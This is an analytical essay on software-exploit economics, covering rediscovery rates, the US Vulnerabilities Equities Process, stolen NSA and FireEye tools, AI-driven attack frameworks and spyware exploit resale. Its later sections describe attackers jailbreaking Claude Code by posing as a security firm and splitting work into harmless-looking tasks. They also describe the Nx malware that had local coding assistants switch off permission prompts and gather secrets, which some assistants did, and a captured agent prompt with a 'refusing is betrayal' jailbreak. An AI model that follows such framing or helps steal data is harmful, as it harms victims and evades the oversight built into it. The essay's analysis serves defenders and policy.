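These are the corrected figures from October 2017. The July version had higher rates for Chrome and Firefox, partly because it counted duplicates that Google's testing software itself had generated. Herr and Schneier (2017) acknowledged two mistakes in October, in *What You See Is What You Get*. The July abstract by Herr and colleagues also suggested that rediscovered US government flaws might account for up to a third of the zero-days detected in use each year. They dropped the calculation behind that claim from the revision because outsiders don't know how the government's flaws differ from others.

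Even after the corrections, the two studies differ widely. Three months after the first report, someone else had reported 9.5% of the Chrome flaws and 20.2% of the Android ones, compared with less than 1% in RAND's data.

The samples probably explain much of this. BUSBY kept flaws it could turn into reliable exploits, and most of them were in closed-source products, especially Microsoft's. Vendors receive a much broader mix, including flaws found with fuzzers, and two people running similar fuzzers will often find the same flaw. Herr and colleagues counted a flaw as rediscovered when both Google's own fuzzer and an outsider found it. Their study measures how often any two searchers find the same flaw, while RAND's measures how often the public finds flaws that one skilled private group already has.

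Both methods also miss cases. Once a patch is out, people have little reason to report the flaw again, so later rediscoveries never enter the vendors' records. OpenSSL's records credit only one of Heartbleed's two finders. RAND's method has a more serious gap for an agency worried about spies, because it still counts a flaw as "alive" when an outsider has found it and kept quiet.

BUSBY's stock of exploits more closely resembles an agency's. But it comes from a single group, and the data are secret, so other researchers cannot check them.

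### What a store of fifty exploits would lose

If RAND's yearly figure, rounded to 5.7%, is accurate, a flaw has a 94.3% chance of going undiscovered for a year. Its chance of going undiscovered for 6.9 years is 0.943 to the power of 6.9, or about 67%, which leaves a 33% chance that somebody finds it. If an agency holds 50 independent flaws, the chance that all of them go undiscovered for a year is 0.943 to the power of 50, or about 5%, so there is about a 95% chance that somebody finds at least one.

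The 33% does not fit RAND's own results. If outsiders found 5.7% of exploits a year, the average life would be about 17 years. For the average to be 6.9 years, outsiders must find about 13.5% a year, and at that rate they find 63% within 6.9 years. RAND's survival table is close to this, with 42% of exploits still alive after seven years.

| | At 5.7% a year | At 13.5% a year |
| --- | --- | --- |
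| One flaw found within 6.9 years | 33% | 63% |
| At least one of 50 found within a year | 95% | 99.9% |
| Average number of the 50 found in a year | 2.9 | 6.7 |

The two rates differ mainly because they describe different sets of exploits. The 5.7% is a share of nearly everything BUSBY held, including exploits for abandoned products, exploits for flaws that had disappeared when a vendor rewrote its code, and exploits of uncertain status. The lifetime estimate leaves all of these out. The 5.7% is also a median, so the rate was higher in half the years. For an agency that wants to know how long a working exploit will last, 13.5% is the better guide. It is close to the 12.7% in *Taking Stock*, but the two studies measured such different things that I would not read much into the agreement.

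Flaws are not really independent either. Researchers told Ablon and Bogart that when one flaw becomes public, others rush to search the same part of the code. Discoveries therefore come in clusters, so an agency should expect more quiet years than the sum implies, and some much worse ones.

The calculation also leaves out leaks. The agency loses only a few of its 50 flaws to rediscovery each year, but a leak can expose all 50 in a day, as the Shadow Brokers did with the NSA's Windows exploits. The agency would lose as many flaws on average from a 5.7% yearly chance of leaking all 50 as from a 5.7% yearly rediscovery rate, but the leak would probably do more harm. The outsiders in RAND's data publicly disclosed the flaws they found, which usually led to a patch. A thief has no reason to disclose them, and also gets working exploits, which typically took BUSBY 22 days to develop from a flaw.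 There have been too few cases like those at the NSA and CIA to estimate the yearly chance of a leak reliably.

An agency can limit this risk by keeping fewer exploits. Ablon and Bogart suggest that, because exploits last so long, their owner may need only a few spares for each product and could report other similar flaws to the vendor. The agency would lose little, and a thief would have less to take.

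### The Vulnerabilities Equities Process

The US government decides which flaws to report through its Vulnerabilities Equities Process (VEP), in which "equities" means the competing interests at stake. The process was secret for years. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, published an earlier version of the policy, *Commercial and Government Information Technology and Industrial Control Product or System Vulnerabilities* (2015), which still carried its "secret" marking. The White House released a new charter on 15 November 2017. According to Inside Privacy's *White House Releases Vulnerability Equities Policy and Processes*, the White House was responding partly to allegations that major attacks had used flaws the government had withheld.

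The U.S. government's Vulnerabilities Equities Process covers flaws that are newly discovered and not publicly known. *White House Releases New Charter for Disclosing Private Sector Cybersecurity Flaws* explains that the agency that finds a flaw sends a secretariat a description, a list of the affected products and a recommendation. The NSA runs the secretariat. The Equities Review Board, which has members from many agencies, then considers whether to tell the vendor or temporarily restrict the information, according to Balch & Bingham's *White House Announces Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process*. The charter, *Vulnerabilities Equities Policy and Process for the United States Government* (2017), favours disclosure unless there is "a demonstrable overriding interest" in using the flaw.

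In a talk on the RAND study, Ablon (2017) listed the four groups of interests: defence; intelligence, law enforcement and operations; commerce; and relations with international partners. Michael Daniel, then the White House cybersecurity coordinator, had published a more concrete list of questions in 2014. Officials were to ask how widely people used the vulnerable system, how much harm an enemy could do with the flaw, how badly the government needed the intelligence, whether it could get that intelligence another way, and how likely somebody else was to discover the flaw. Daniel's list, which predates the Shadow Brokers, has no question about how likely the government was to lose its own copy of the exploit.

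The charter also makes exceptions for flaws covered by agreements with outside partners and for sensitive operations, and the details are classified. An agency that buys an exploit under a contract forbidding disclosure may therefore avoid the ordinary review.

In a blog post quoted in the National Cryptologic Foundation's *Vulnerabilities in the Spotlight* (2017), Daniel's successor, Rob Joyce, argued that the government needed to keep some flaws secret for use against highly capable adversaries who might otherwise go undetected. He called weighing the risks and benefits "a vital responsibility". In *OTI's Statement on the Vulnerabilities Equities Process Charter* (2017), New America's Open Technology Institute, a policy group that had campaigned to reform the process, welcomed the charter's release.

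Some critics thought the process disclosed too little, while others questioned whether it should be making these decisions at all. Herr told CyberScoop in July 2017 that, with rediscovery so common, agencies should keep fewer flaws or examine them more aggressively. He was relying on the uncorrected figures, but the corrected ones support the same conclusion. Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* argues that if rediscovery is instead rare, a board acting in good faith would seldom vote to disclose. It also cites Dave Aitel and Matt Tait, who considered the process "ill-equipped" to settle such technical and operational questions.

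RAND's results partly support Aitel and Tait. The board judges flaws one at a time, but none of the characteristics RAND tested predicted how long a flaw would stay secret. An average rate can help the board decide how many flaws to keep, but it doesn't help much in deciding which ones. The NSA's role is also awkward, because it runs the secretariat and is a major user of the flaws under review.

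### Buckeye: NSA tools in use a year before the leak

An agency can also lose an exploit by using it, and this appears to have happened to the NSA. Symantec reported in *Buckeye* in May 2019 that an espionage group of that name, which other researchers link to China, had used NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published their set.

The attacks began in March 2016. They hit telecommunications companies, research firms and schools or universities in Belgium, Hong Kong, Luxembourg, the Philippines and Vietnam, according to Cybersecurity Help's *Chinese-linked cyberspies used Equation Group tools*. Buckeye used a version of DoublePulsar, the backdoor that later appeared in the leak, and delivered it with the exploit tool Bemstour. Bemstour relied on two Windows flaws. Microsoft patched one in March 2017 but the other only in March 2019, after Symantec reported it.

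The dates rule out the April 2017 publication as the source, and the differences between Buckeye's variants and the published ones are further evidence against it. Symantec thought Buckeye might have captured the code during an NSA attack on the group's computers and built its own version from that. The Hacker News (2019) quotes the firm's other explanations, a poorly secured NSA server or a rogue insider, which Symantec considered less well supported by the technical evidence. CERT-EU (2019), the computer emergency team of the EU's institutions, recorded how Buckeye got the tools as unknown.

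Eric Chien, a security director at Symantec, told CBS News that the firm had never seen such a case. He was also surprised that the tools had been used for so long without anyone noticing. They remained in use into 2018, after Buckeye had apparently disappeared and US prosecutors had indicted three alleged members. Threatpost reports that Symantec could not tell whether the group had carried on or passed the tools to somebody else.

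### Jian: a copied zero-day

The evidence of copying is stronger in the second case. In 2017, researchers attributed a Windows zero-day exploit to APT31, another espionage group linked to China. The exploit gave an intruder already on a machine more control over it. In 2021, Check Point Research's *The Story of Jian* concluded that APT31 had rebuilt the exploit, which Check Point called Jian, from an NSA exploit called EpMe.

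EpMe was among the tools that the Shadow Brokers published, so Check Point could compare it directly with APT31's program. Both attacked the same flaw with very similar code. Vumetric's *Chinese hackers used NSA exploit years before Shadow Brokers leak* (2021) reports that Check Point also concluded that APT31 had worked from both the 32-bit and 64-bit versions of the original. Two teams can find the same flaw independently but are unlikely to write such similar code to exploit it.

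Check Point's *Jian* dates the copying to 2014 and the first use to 2015 at the latest. Microsoft patched the flaw in March 2017, after the US defence company Lockheed Martin reported the exploit. Check Point took Lockheed Martin's report as a hint that APT31 had used its copy of the American exploit against an American target, which would have been while the flaw was still a zero-day.

How APT31 obtained EpMe also has to be inferred. The group may have captured it while watching a third party's network that the NSA was also attacking. The researchers' abstract for a talk at the AVAR security conference says that the evidence "points at" capture and adaptation. Check Point Research's *A Deep Dive into DoubleFeature, Equation Group's Post-Exploitation Dashboard* (2021) says only that the makers of Jian must have gained early access "some other way" than through the public leak. The dates alone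 would also allow an earlier, private leak. The Shadow Brokers' files seem to have left the NSA in 2012 or 2013, so whoever held them could have passed EpMe on before 2014.

RAND's definition of a living exploit also doesn't account for copies like Jian. By that definition, EpMe would have counted as alive until March 2017, although a hostile group had been using a copy for about two years. None of the developers whom Ablon and Bogart interviewed thought that a customer's use had killed one of their exploits. But developers would probably never hear of a copy like Jian, so their experience is weak evidence that such copying is rare.

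### Old rates and AI search

RAND's data end in March 2016 and those from *Taking Stock* end in 2017, years before language models could search large programs for flaws. Rediscovery rates depend on how many people are searching and how similar their methods are, and AI changes both. Herr and colleagues noted that a widely available tool makes adversaries more likely to find the same flaw. If thousands of people search the same code with the same few models, their discoveries will probably overlap more.

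Exploit developers may also lose some of their best places to look for bugs. One developer advised searching the parts of a program that are "the most annoying" to read, because fuzzers and bug hunters were less likely to have covered them. A scaffold like Anthropic's can search tedious code easily, and AI models have already found old, unpatched flaws that people had missed.

If this doubled the yearly risk behind RAND's lifetime estimate, the average exploit would last about three and a half years instead of 6.9. An agency with 50 flaws would lose about 13 in the first year instead of seven. The doubling is only an assumption, and the agency could use the same models to find replacements. But it would have less time to use each flaw before someone else finds it, which strengthens the case for reporting flaws to vendors sooner.

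## Security testing tools used by attackers, from Cobalt Strike to AI agents, 2020 to 2026

Makers of security testing tools sell their software or give it away because they want people to use it, whereas the NSA wanted to keep EternalBlue to itself. The staff or consultants who use such tools to imitate an attacker are often called a red team. Red-team tools mostly rely on flaws and methods that are already public, which gave the security firm FireEye an unusually good way to respond when someone stole its collection in 2020.

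### FireEye's stolen tools

On 8 December 2020, FireEye (2020) announced that a state-sponsored attacker had taken its red team's tools. They ranged from short scripts for gathering information about a target to full frameworks resembling Cobalt Strike and Metasploit, two widely used testing tools. None of the tools contained a zero-day exploit, and FireEye had already published many of them. Others were public tools it had altered to get past basic detection, and it had written some itself.

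With the announcement, FireEye published hundreds of detection rules. A detection rule describes a trace that a tool leaves behind, such as a run of bytes in a file or a pattern in network traffic, so that security software can raise an alarm when it finds it. FireEye wrote rules for free programs as well as its own products, so organisations that were not customers could use them too. It also listed the known vulnerabilities that organisations should patch to make the tools less effective.

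The detection rules made the stolen tools riskier to use, because running an unaltered one might set off an alarm at any organisation that had loaded the rules. A capable thief could rewrite a tool until its rule no longer matched, but thieves steal tools in large part to avoid that kind of work.

FireEye could do this because it knew what it had lost, while the CIA had to guess after Vault 7. FireEye also had no undisclosed software vulnerabilities to protect. If the NSA had published rules for detecting its own tools, it would have exposed its operations to the people it was spying on. FireEye already wrote detection rules as part of its business, and its customers and partners could install them quickly. The result resembled the "mitigation packages" that the CIA's task force had wanted the agency's hackers to prepare.

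On the day FireEye announced the theft, it had seen nobody use the stolen tools, and CISA's *Theft of FireEye Red Team Tools* (2020), an alert the US cybersecurity agency issued that day, mentions no reports of misuse. These statements reveal little about what happened later. FireEye did not expect the theft to advance the attacker's abilities much. A news report quoted in Schneier's *FireEye Hacked* (2020) similarly contrasts the NSA's purpose-made weapons with FireEye's tools, which were based largely on malware the company had seen in other people's attacks. A state that could break into FireEye probably knew most of the methods already.

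### Cobalt Strike and its cracked copies

Suppose a consultant testing a clinic's security has broken in through the booking form and controls one computer. Cobalt Strike is made for the next stage, which is finding out how far an intruder could go from there. It installs a small program on the computer, and the program contacts a server run by the consultant and waits for instructions. The consultant can then collect passwords, try to reach other machines and see whether anyone at the clinic notices. A ransomware gang has to do the same things between breaking in and locking the files.

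Cobalt Strike dates from 2012, and the security company Fortra has owned it since 2020. Fortra vets buyers and holds them to usage restrictions and export controls. Criminals avoid these checks by altering an older version to run without a valid licence and sharing the "cracked" copy. The Record's *Malicious use of Cobalt Strike down 80% after crackdown, Fortra says* describes criminals downloading such copies from illegal marketplaces. Even very good vetting can't prevent this once one cracked copy gets out, because that copy can supply any number of gangs.

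Attackers used a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike against Ireland's Health Service Executive in 2021. By the time they demanded a ransom, they had taken over more than 80% of its IT system and forced the organisation of over 100,000 people offline, according to Microsoft. Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links ransomware families associated with cracked copies to more than 68 attacks on healthcare organisations in more than 19 countries. That figure counts attacks linked to the families, so Cobalt Strike may not have played a part in every one. Microsoft had also seen groups working for Russia, China, Vietnam and Iran use cracked copies.

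On 31 March 2023, a federal court in New York allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a group through which health organisations share security information, to disrupt the criminals' servers. The three could now notify internet providers and national response teams, who would help take servers offline, cutting the criminals off from the computers they had infected. The case included copyright claims because the criminals had copied and altered Microsoft's and Fortra's code. Microsoft expected the criminals to try to rebuild.

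Police forces followed with Operation Morpheus, led by Britain's National Crime Agency. According to Europol, they flagged 690 internet addresses in 27 countries to their hosting companies between 24 and 28 June 2024. By the end of that week, 593 of the addresses (86%) were down.

In 2025 Fortra announced that the number of unauthorised copies of Cobalt Strike "observed in the wild" had fallen by 80% in two years. ITPro adds that this is a daily count. It therefore measures how many running copies Fortra and its partners can see on a typical day, which is not quite the same as "malicious use", the term in The Record's headline. The count leaves out unused copies and well-hidden servers. It also falls when a gang switches to a different tool, even if the gang carries out as many attacks as before. Fortra's announcement does not give the number of copies at the start or end of the period.

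Faster takedowns could also explain much of the fall. In a hypothetical case where criminals start ten new servers a day and each survives for 50 days, 500 are running at any time. If investigators cut the lifetime to ten days, the number running falls by 80%, to 100, even though criminals still start ten a day. Fortra reports that the average time between detecting a server and taking it down has dropped to less than a week in the United States and less than two weeks worldwide.

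This would still be a real gain, because a gang that loses a server during an attack loses time and may lose access to the victim. Fortra has regained more control over Cobalt Strike than most owners in these cases have over their tools. That took a court order, years of police work and a steady stream of takedown notices. Fortra also had legal grounds to act because the copies were unauthorised, which the maker of a free tool lacks, having given everyone permission to copy it.

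### HexStrike AI, Villager and CyberStrikeAI

A human tester runs dozens of separate programs, reads their output and decides what to try next. Since 2025, several developers have published frameworks that use a language model to make those decisions. These frameworks are scaffolding that the user connects to whatever model is available.

The security researcher Muhammad Osama published HexStrike AI as free software in 2025. It lets an AI model run more than 150 security programs, and it turns a user's vague instruction into a sequence of technical steps. Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Hexstrike-AI Tool to Accelerate Exploitation* lists its uses as penetration testing (authorised attempts to break in), searching for vulnerabilities, bug bounties and security research.

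The first reports of hostile use came from criminal forums. In September 2025, Check Point wrote that attackers were discussing, within hours of the tool's release, how to use it against newly disclosed flaws in Citrix NetScaler, equipment that many companies use for remote access. They claimed to have cut the time needed for an exploit from days to under ten minutes. iTnews' *Agentic cyber security AI abused for Citrix Netscaler attacks* reports that the evidence included screenshots of posts by alleged attackers. People on such forums often have something to sell or a reputation to build, so their posts are poor evidence that a tool worked, though they are good evidence of interest in it.

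Others repeated the claim with more certainty. OECD's *HexStrike AI Weaponized for Rapid Zero-Day Exploits Against Citrix Systems* (2025), an entry in a public database of AI incidents, states that attackers' use of the tool "directly led to" exploitation, but the news story it cites is headlined "Crims boast of using HexStrike AI against Citrix bugs".

Better evidence appeared a few months later in the February 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*. It describes how, in late 2025, APT31 (the group that had copied the NSA's EpMe exploit) posed as a security researcher trying out HexStrike and had Google's Gemini model analyse ways of attacking specific targets in the United States. Google disabled the accounts and did not report a break-in.

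In the May edition, Google Threat Intelligence Group reported that a suspected China-linked group had deployed HexStrike and a similar free framework, Strix, against a Japanese technology firm and a prominent East Asian cybersecurity platform. HexStrike mapped the targets' exposed systems and selected which program to run next, while Strix looked for vulnerabilities and checked whether they were real. The report confirms hostile use of HexStrike within about nine months of its release, though that use may have begun much sooner. Google did not report whether the group breached either target.

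The evidence that attackers use Villager is weaker. The Chinese company Cyberspike released it in July 2025 through Python's official package library and presented it as a red-team product. It connects models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek to Kali Linux, a free operating system packed with security tools. Regalado and Rousseau (2025), in *Cyberspike Villager*, counted 10,030 downloads in two months. Nobody knows how many of those came from criminals, testers, curious students or automated systems that copy every new package.

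Regalado and Rousseau have some reason to distrust Villager's maker. They found hardly any trace of a legitimate business behind it, and its earlier product contained AsyncRAT, a program for secretly controlling other people's computers. Villager also runs its tools in temporary containers that wipe their logs after 24 hours, though a consultant hired by the clinic would want to keep those logs to write the report.

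But Regalado and Rousseau also conclude that attackers have already deployed Villager, because they found it on VirusTotal, a website where anyone can upload a file for scanning. An upload shows only that somebody had the file, and that person could have been an attacker, a victim or another researcher. The uploads they describe in detail are of an older product from the company behind Villager, and they don't name any victims. Their employer, Straiker, sells protection against AI attacks.

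A developer in China who uses the name Ed1s0nZ built CyberStrikeAI and offers it as a free platform for security testing. In February 2026, Amazon described a Russian-speaking attacker of limited skill who had used commercial AI services to help break into more than 600 Fortinet firewalls in 55 countries. The following month, the security firm Team Cymru reported that a server involved in the campaign had been running CyberStrikeAI.

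This ties CyberStrikeAI to a real attacker but does not show how much the tool contributed. Amazon found that the attacker got in through weak passwords and management pages left open to the internet, without exploiting a flaw in the firewalls. A patient person could have done the same by hand, but the AI seems to have let someone with little skill do it hundreds of times.

### The campaign that Anthropic reported in November 2025

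APT31 posed as a security researcher, a tactic Anthropic had already described in more detail. In November 2025, the company reported that a group it believed to be sponsored by the Chinese state had used its coding agent, Claude Code, to try to spy on about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. The attackers succeeded in a small number of cases.

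The attackers connected the agent to ordinary, freely available testing tools. They used the model through accounts rather than stealing it. To get its help, they told the model that it worked for a legitimate security firm, the sort of customer it was supposed to help, and was carrying out defensive tests. They also split the work into small tasks that looked harmless on their own.

Anthropic estimated that the model did 80% to 90% of the work, with people stepping in at perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. The model also reported obtaining passwords that did not work and presented public information as a secret discovery. Somebody therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic saw as an obstacle to fully automatic attacks.

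Outside researchers doubted parts of the account. Anthropic had published no technical traces, such as the addresses of the attackers' servers, that would have let other firms look for the same group or confirm the account. It also did not explain in detail how it had measured the 80% to 90%. Kevin Beaumont, a security researcher, thought the attackers had invented nothing new. Dan Tentler, who runs a testing firm, doubted that they could get so much more out of the model than its honest users could. Critics also pointed out that a company selling AI for defence benefits from alarming stories about AI attacks.

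The missing traces are still a fair complaint, because Anthropic's own account is almost the only evidence for the scale of the campaign. Tentler's objection is weaker now. By 2026, Anthropic's researchers had models finding and exploiting flaws with a very simple scaffold, and Google had described other groups using agents against real targets. These later reports make Anthropic's account more plausible, but they don't confirm what happened in September 2025, when Anthropic detected the activity.

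Anthropic ended that group's access through the accounts by closing them, but Osama can't stop people who have downloaded HexStrike from using it. A free framework still needs a model, so an attacker who loses an account has to find another model.

### Borrowing other people's models

Attackers can use an AI model that the victim has already installed. In August 2025, attackers put tampered versions of Nx, a popular free tool for building software, into the library programmers download it from. The malicious code searched the programmer's computer for AI coding assistants, including those from Anthropic, Google and Amazon. If it found one, it switched off the assistant's usual requests for permission and prompted it to search the disk for passwords, keys and cryptocurrency wallets. The code then posted what it had collected to a public page in the victim's account on GitHub, a code-sharing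 site.

The tampered versions were available for only a few hours, and some assistants refused. Those that complied were already running on their owners' machines, so the attackers did not have to pay for a model or bring a search program that antivirus software might recognise. Anyone who controls the instructions given to an assistant can use its permission to read a programmer's files.

Attackers also look for models on the open internet, because some companies run a model on their own server and forget to restrict access to it. In summer 2026, Symantec researchers set up a decoy that looked like such a server. Markovic (2026) reports in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense* that the operators of an attack agent sent the decoy their entire set of instructions, expecting a real model to carry them out.

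The instructions told the model to look for new targets, exploit common web software, steal databases and passwords, and install programs that mine cryptocurrency. The model was to continue for up to 100,000 steps without asking a human. The request described about 74 tools and came with a jailbreak, text meant to stop a model from refusing. One part of the jailbreak cast the model as a fictional companion for whom refusing would be a betrayal.

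Symantec's decoy had no model behind it and carried out none of this. The capture shows what the operators intended, but not how well the agent performs on a real model or how many victims it has had. The decoy also received more than 127,000 outside requests from tens of thousands of addresses, most of them sent to scan for models, try stolen keys or find exposed configuration files.

An attacker who uses a stranger's model pays nothing, stays anonymous and need not worry that a developer will close the account. Stolen cloud keys bring similar benefits, and thieves now check whether a key gives access to AI. In *Somebody Is Hunting For Your AI API Keys*, the pseudonymous researcher hrbrmstr (2026) left fake Amazon cloud keys on decoy machines. Over six days, one operator stole 53 of them and tried each on Amazon's cheapest AI model within ten seconds of taking it. In *Beyond valid credentials*,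 McCloskey (2026) found criminal platforms that test stolen keys for access to AI models and record that access separately from other kinds.

These thefts weaken one of the defences against free attack frameworks, the AI provider's ability to see requests. Google could see APT31's requests because the group sent them to Gemini. If the group had used a hijacked server instead, the server's owner might have noticed only a larger electricity bill. Running an open-weight model on the group's own computers would have hidden the requests even better.

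### What a defender's prompts can reveal

Attackers can also steal a security team's exchanges with an AI model. If the team asks a model to check a clinic's booking software, for example, it sends the model the source code, and the answer may describe an unpatched flaw. Anyone who copies that exchange gets a zero-day without having to search for it.

*Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports a test of whether people actually copy such exchanges. Moore heads research at Dragos, which protects industrial systems. Between July and November 2026, his team sent nearly two million prompts to widely used AI services. Each prompt contained unique web links and keys to empty Amazon cloud accounts, which no honest recipient had any reason to use. If someone tried a key, Dragos could tell which prompt that person had read.

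Attackers were stealing data from three companies that run models for customers, and none of the three knew until Dragos told them. In the largest theft, they took every request Dragos sent during a few short periods in late October. KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers* explains that some of the stolen keys came from requests the provider had rejected before they reached a model. Dragos infers that the attacker was copying requests as they arrived. If so, a customer's instruction not to store the prompt could not have protected it. Some of the requests stolen from the other two providers carried that instruction.

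The thieves tested some of the keys within hours. They searched the accounts for more passwords and tried to switch on Amazon's AI models and add users of their own. On 1 November, one attacker also began using ARTEX, an AI-driven penetration testing framework, according to *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (Constantin, 2026). The attacker's activity was recorded, but KBY Technologies notes that the attacker used ARTEX only to confirm that the keys still worked.

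Some prompts leaked without a break-in. Sellers on a marketplace that sends each request to the cheapest seller recorded what passed through their machines, and one person on a home connection in France typed in the planted passwords by hand. A Chinese AI laboratory, which Dragos did not name, opened the links in more than half of the prompts sent to its models. According to *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), a digest by the anoni.net community, the Chinese developer MiniMax attributed similar behaviour in its own systems to security monitoring, which it said had extracted links from some requests and automatically opened a portion of them.

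On 22 November, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many providers, announced in *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) that it had removed three of them. It also withdrew the "zero data retention" label from 125 of the services it lists, some only as a precaution. Neither OpenRouter nor Dragos has named the providers, so outsiders cannot tell whether OpenRouter removed the same three that Dragos found.

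Dragos planted keys and links, not software flaws, so its test gives no evidence that anyone is searching stolen prompts for zero-days. But the thieves took whole requests, and Dragos thinks they almost certainly copied real customers' requests too. Security teams have more reason than most customers to know which companies handle their prompts, because a stolen description of a flaw stays useful for much longer than a stolen key, which a customer can cancel in minutes.

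### Should anyone publish these tools?

Moore also created Metasploit, which anyone, including attackers, can download for free. Security researchers have argued for years about whether releasing such tools does more good than harm.

Supporters of open publication say that attackers will have capable tools anyway, while a small company's only security specialist may be unable to afford Cobalt Strike. FireEye's experience gives them some support, since it had already published many of its tools and expected the theft of the rest to add little to what a strong attacker could already do. Open code also lets every security firm study a tool and write detection rules for it. Ransomware gangs obtained Cobalt Strike despite Fortra's vetting, so charging for a tool may exclude defenders with little money more reliably than it excludes criminals.

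Opponents reply that most attackers are less capable than those who stole FireEye's tools. Ready-made code helps less skilled criminals most, as it did with WannaCry. The publisher of a free tool also gives up the legal grounds that Fortra used to get cracked copies of Cobalt Strike taken down.

Whether a free tool helps the clinic or its attackers more depends partly on how good both sides already are. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) discusses a model by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe in which extra effort on both sides favours attackers at first and defenders later. A simple version shows why. Suppose the booking software has 20 flaws, both sides are equally likely to find each one, and the clinic fixes whatever it finds. The attacker can use only the flaws the clinic has missed.

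| Each side's chance of finding a given flaw | Flaws the attacker finds, on average | Of these, flaws the clinic has missed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10% | 2 | 1.8 |
| 50% | 10 | 5 |
| 90% | 18 | 1.8 |

A free tool harms the clinic if it takes both sides from 10% to 50%, but helps it if it takes them from 50% to 90%. The calculation assumes the clinic runs the tool as diligently as the attacker does and fixes everything it finds. Murphy and Stone doubt that most organisations come close to this. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy to install security updates within two weeks, and 19% had given staff any security training in the past year.

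Many small organisations have nobody to run free security tools, which weakens the claim that these tools protect small defenders. But withholding the tools wouldn't necessarily protect those organisations, because they often depend on consultants, volunteers and software vendors who may use free tools themselves. A clinic benefits if its software vendor runs a free scanner, even if nobody at the clinic has heard of the scanner.

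Publishers can also leave out some features or delay a release. A scanner that looks for missing patches is far more useful to the clinic than a feature that wipes logs or hides from antivirus software. A researcher with a working exploit for a new flaw can wait to publish it until people have had time to install the patch. Such choices would have made very little difference to honest users of Villager or HexStrike.

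AI makes it harder to decide whether to release a framework, because the framework can become more dangerous after its developer has stopped working on it. Most of HexStrike's 150 programs were already available, and a stronger model can use them better without any change to HexStrike. Old vulnerability reports can become more dangerous in the same way. Google's analysts saw attackers experimenting with a free plug-in for Anthropic's coding agent. The plug-in was built from more than 85,000 vulnerability reports that a Chinese bug bounty platform had collected between 2010 and 2016. The people who filed those reports wanted companies to fix the flaws, and could hardly have expected a model to use the reports to learn how to find new ones. The developer of a free framework cannot control which model people will connect to it, which is one argument for restricting the release of the strongest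 models.

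## Commercial spyware and the resale of exploits, 2021 to 2026

Exploits from the commercial spyware trade have reached Russian spies and Chinese thieves, even though spyware companies choose their customers, unlike developers who release free attack frameworks for anyone to download. These companies also have good reason to guard their exploits, which lose most of their value once Apple or Google fixes the flaws.

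### From the researcher to the government customer

A researcher who finds a flaw in the iPhone's browser can report it to Apple or sell it to an exploit broker or a spyware vendor. The spyware vendor joins several exploits into a chain, adds a program that collects messages and locations from the phone, and may also run the servers that deliver the attack. The customer, usually a police force or an intelligence agency, then has to do little more than pick the targets. In March 2023 Google was tracking more than 30 spyware vendors. *Spyware vendors use 0-days and n-days against popular platforms* (Lecigne, 2023) describes them as arming governments that could not have developed these tools themselves. Other companies sell exploits to agencies that have their own hackers.

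Exploits are hard to trade because the seller can't show how one works without giving it away, and a patch may ruin it a week after the sale. Contracts therefore spread out the payments. Zero Day's *Former Trenchant Exec Sold Stolen Code to Russian Buyer* (2025) draws on court records to describe contracts in which the buyer paid a first sum after confirming that the code worked and promised more if it kept working. The seller could also earn money by updating an exploit after a patch. Both buyer and seller lose if someone reports the flaw to a vendor such as Apple.

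Control over the tool weakens with each sale. A spyware vendor that runs the delivery servers can cut off a customer who misuses them, but a broker who has handed over the code cannot take it back. A seller may promise not to sell the same exploit to anyone else, but the buyer will struggle to find out if the seller breaks that promise, and can hardly sue over it in open court.

### Intellexa's and NSO's exploits in Russian hands

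In August 2024 Google reported that suspected Russian state hackers were using exploits that closely matched those of two spyware vendors, Intellexa and NSO Group. *State-backed attackers and commercial surveillance vendors repeatedly use the same exploits* (Lecigne, 2024) describes three rounds of attacks through hacked Mongolian government websites. These were watering-hole attacks, in which attackers tamper with a site that their targets already visit. Google linked them with moderate confidence to APT29, a group backed by the Russian government.

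The first two rounds, in November 2023 and February 2024, attacked iPhones and stole browser cookies, the small files that keep a user logged in. A stolen cookie can let a thief into an email account without the password. The exploit triggered the browser flaw with exactly the same code that Intellexa had used in September 2023. The two exploits also shared supporting tools for getting past the iPhone's other defences.

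In July 2024 the attackers turned to Chrome on Android phones, using a chain of two exploits. The first used a flaw that Google had caught NSO Group exploiting in May. It triggered the flaw in a very similar way to NSO's exploit, but the rest of the code was different, and it worked on only three versions of Chrome, while NSO's worked on versions 107 to 124. The second exploit, which escaped from the browser's sandbox, resembled one that Intellexa had used against a flaw from 2021.

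The Russian attacks came about two months after the spyware vendors' known use of the same flaws. The vendors had used the flaws as zero-days, but Apple and Google had since released patches, so the Russians were using them as N-days. An iPhone with the current software was safe from the first two rounds of attacks.

Google does not know how the attackers got the exploits. They might have bought them from an insider or from someone who also supplied the spyware vendors. The title of Lawfare's *Using Exploits to Steal Exploits Is as Old as Time* raises the possibility that they stole them. They could also have captured the exploit code during an attack, as APT31 apparently did with an NSA exploit, or worked backwards from the patches.

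The attackers could have built the Chrome exploit by studying a patch, but this poorly explains the iPhone exploit, which included Intellexa's supporting tools as well as the flaw that a patch would reveal. Google thought the match strongly suggested that the attackers' exploit and Intellexa's had the same author or supplier. They probably did have the same author, but that doesn't show how the attackers got the exploit, because a copy stolen from Intellexa would have the same author too.

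### Peter Williams and Operation Zero

The route is much clearer in the case of Trenchant, which makes exploits and other hacking tools and sells them only to the US government and its allies. The American defence company L3Harris formed Trenchant from Azimuth Security and Linchpin Labs, which it bought in 2018. Peter Williams, an Australian who had worked for his country's equivalent of the NSA, joined one of Trenchant's predecessors in 2016. He became Trenchant's general manager in October 2024, when he had already been stealing from the company for more than two years.

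Williams pleaded guilty in October 2025 to two counts of stealing trade secrets. The secrets included at least eight "cyber-exploit components", according to the Justice Department's *Former General Manager for U.S. Defense Contractor Pleads Guilty*. He sold them to a Russian broker that advertises itself as a supplier to the Russian government. The court papers do not name the broker, but the US Treasury later confirmed it was Operation Zero.

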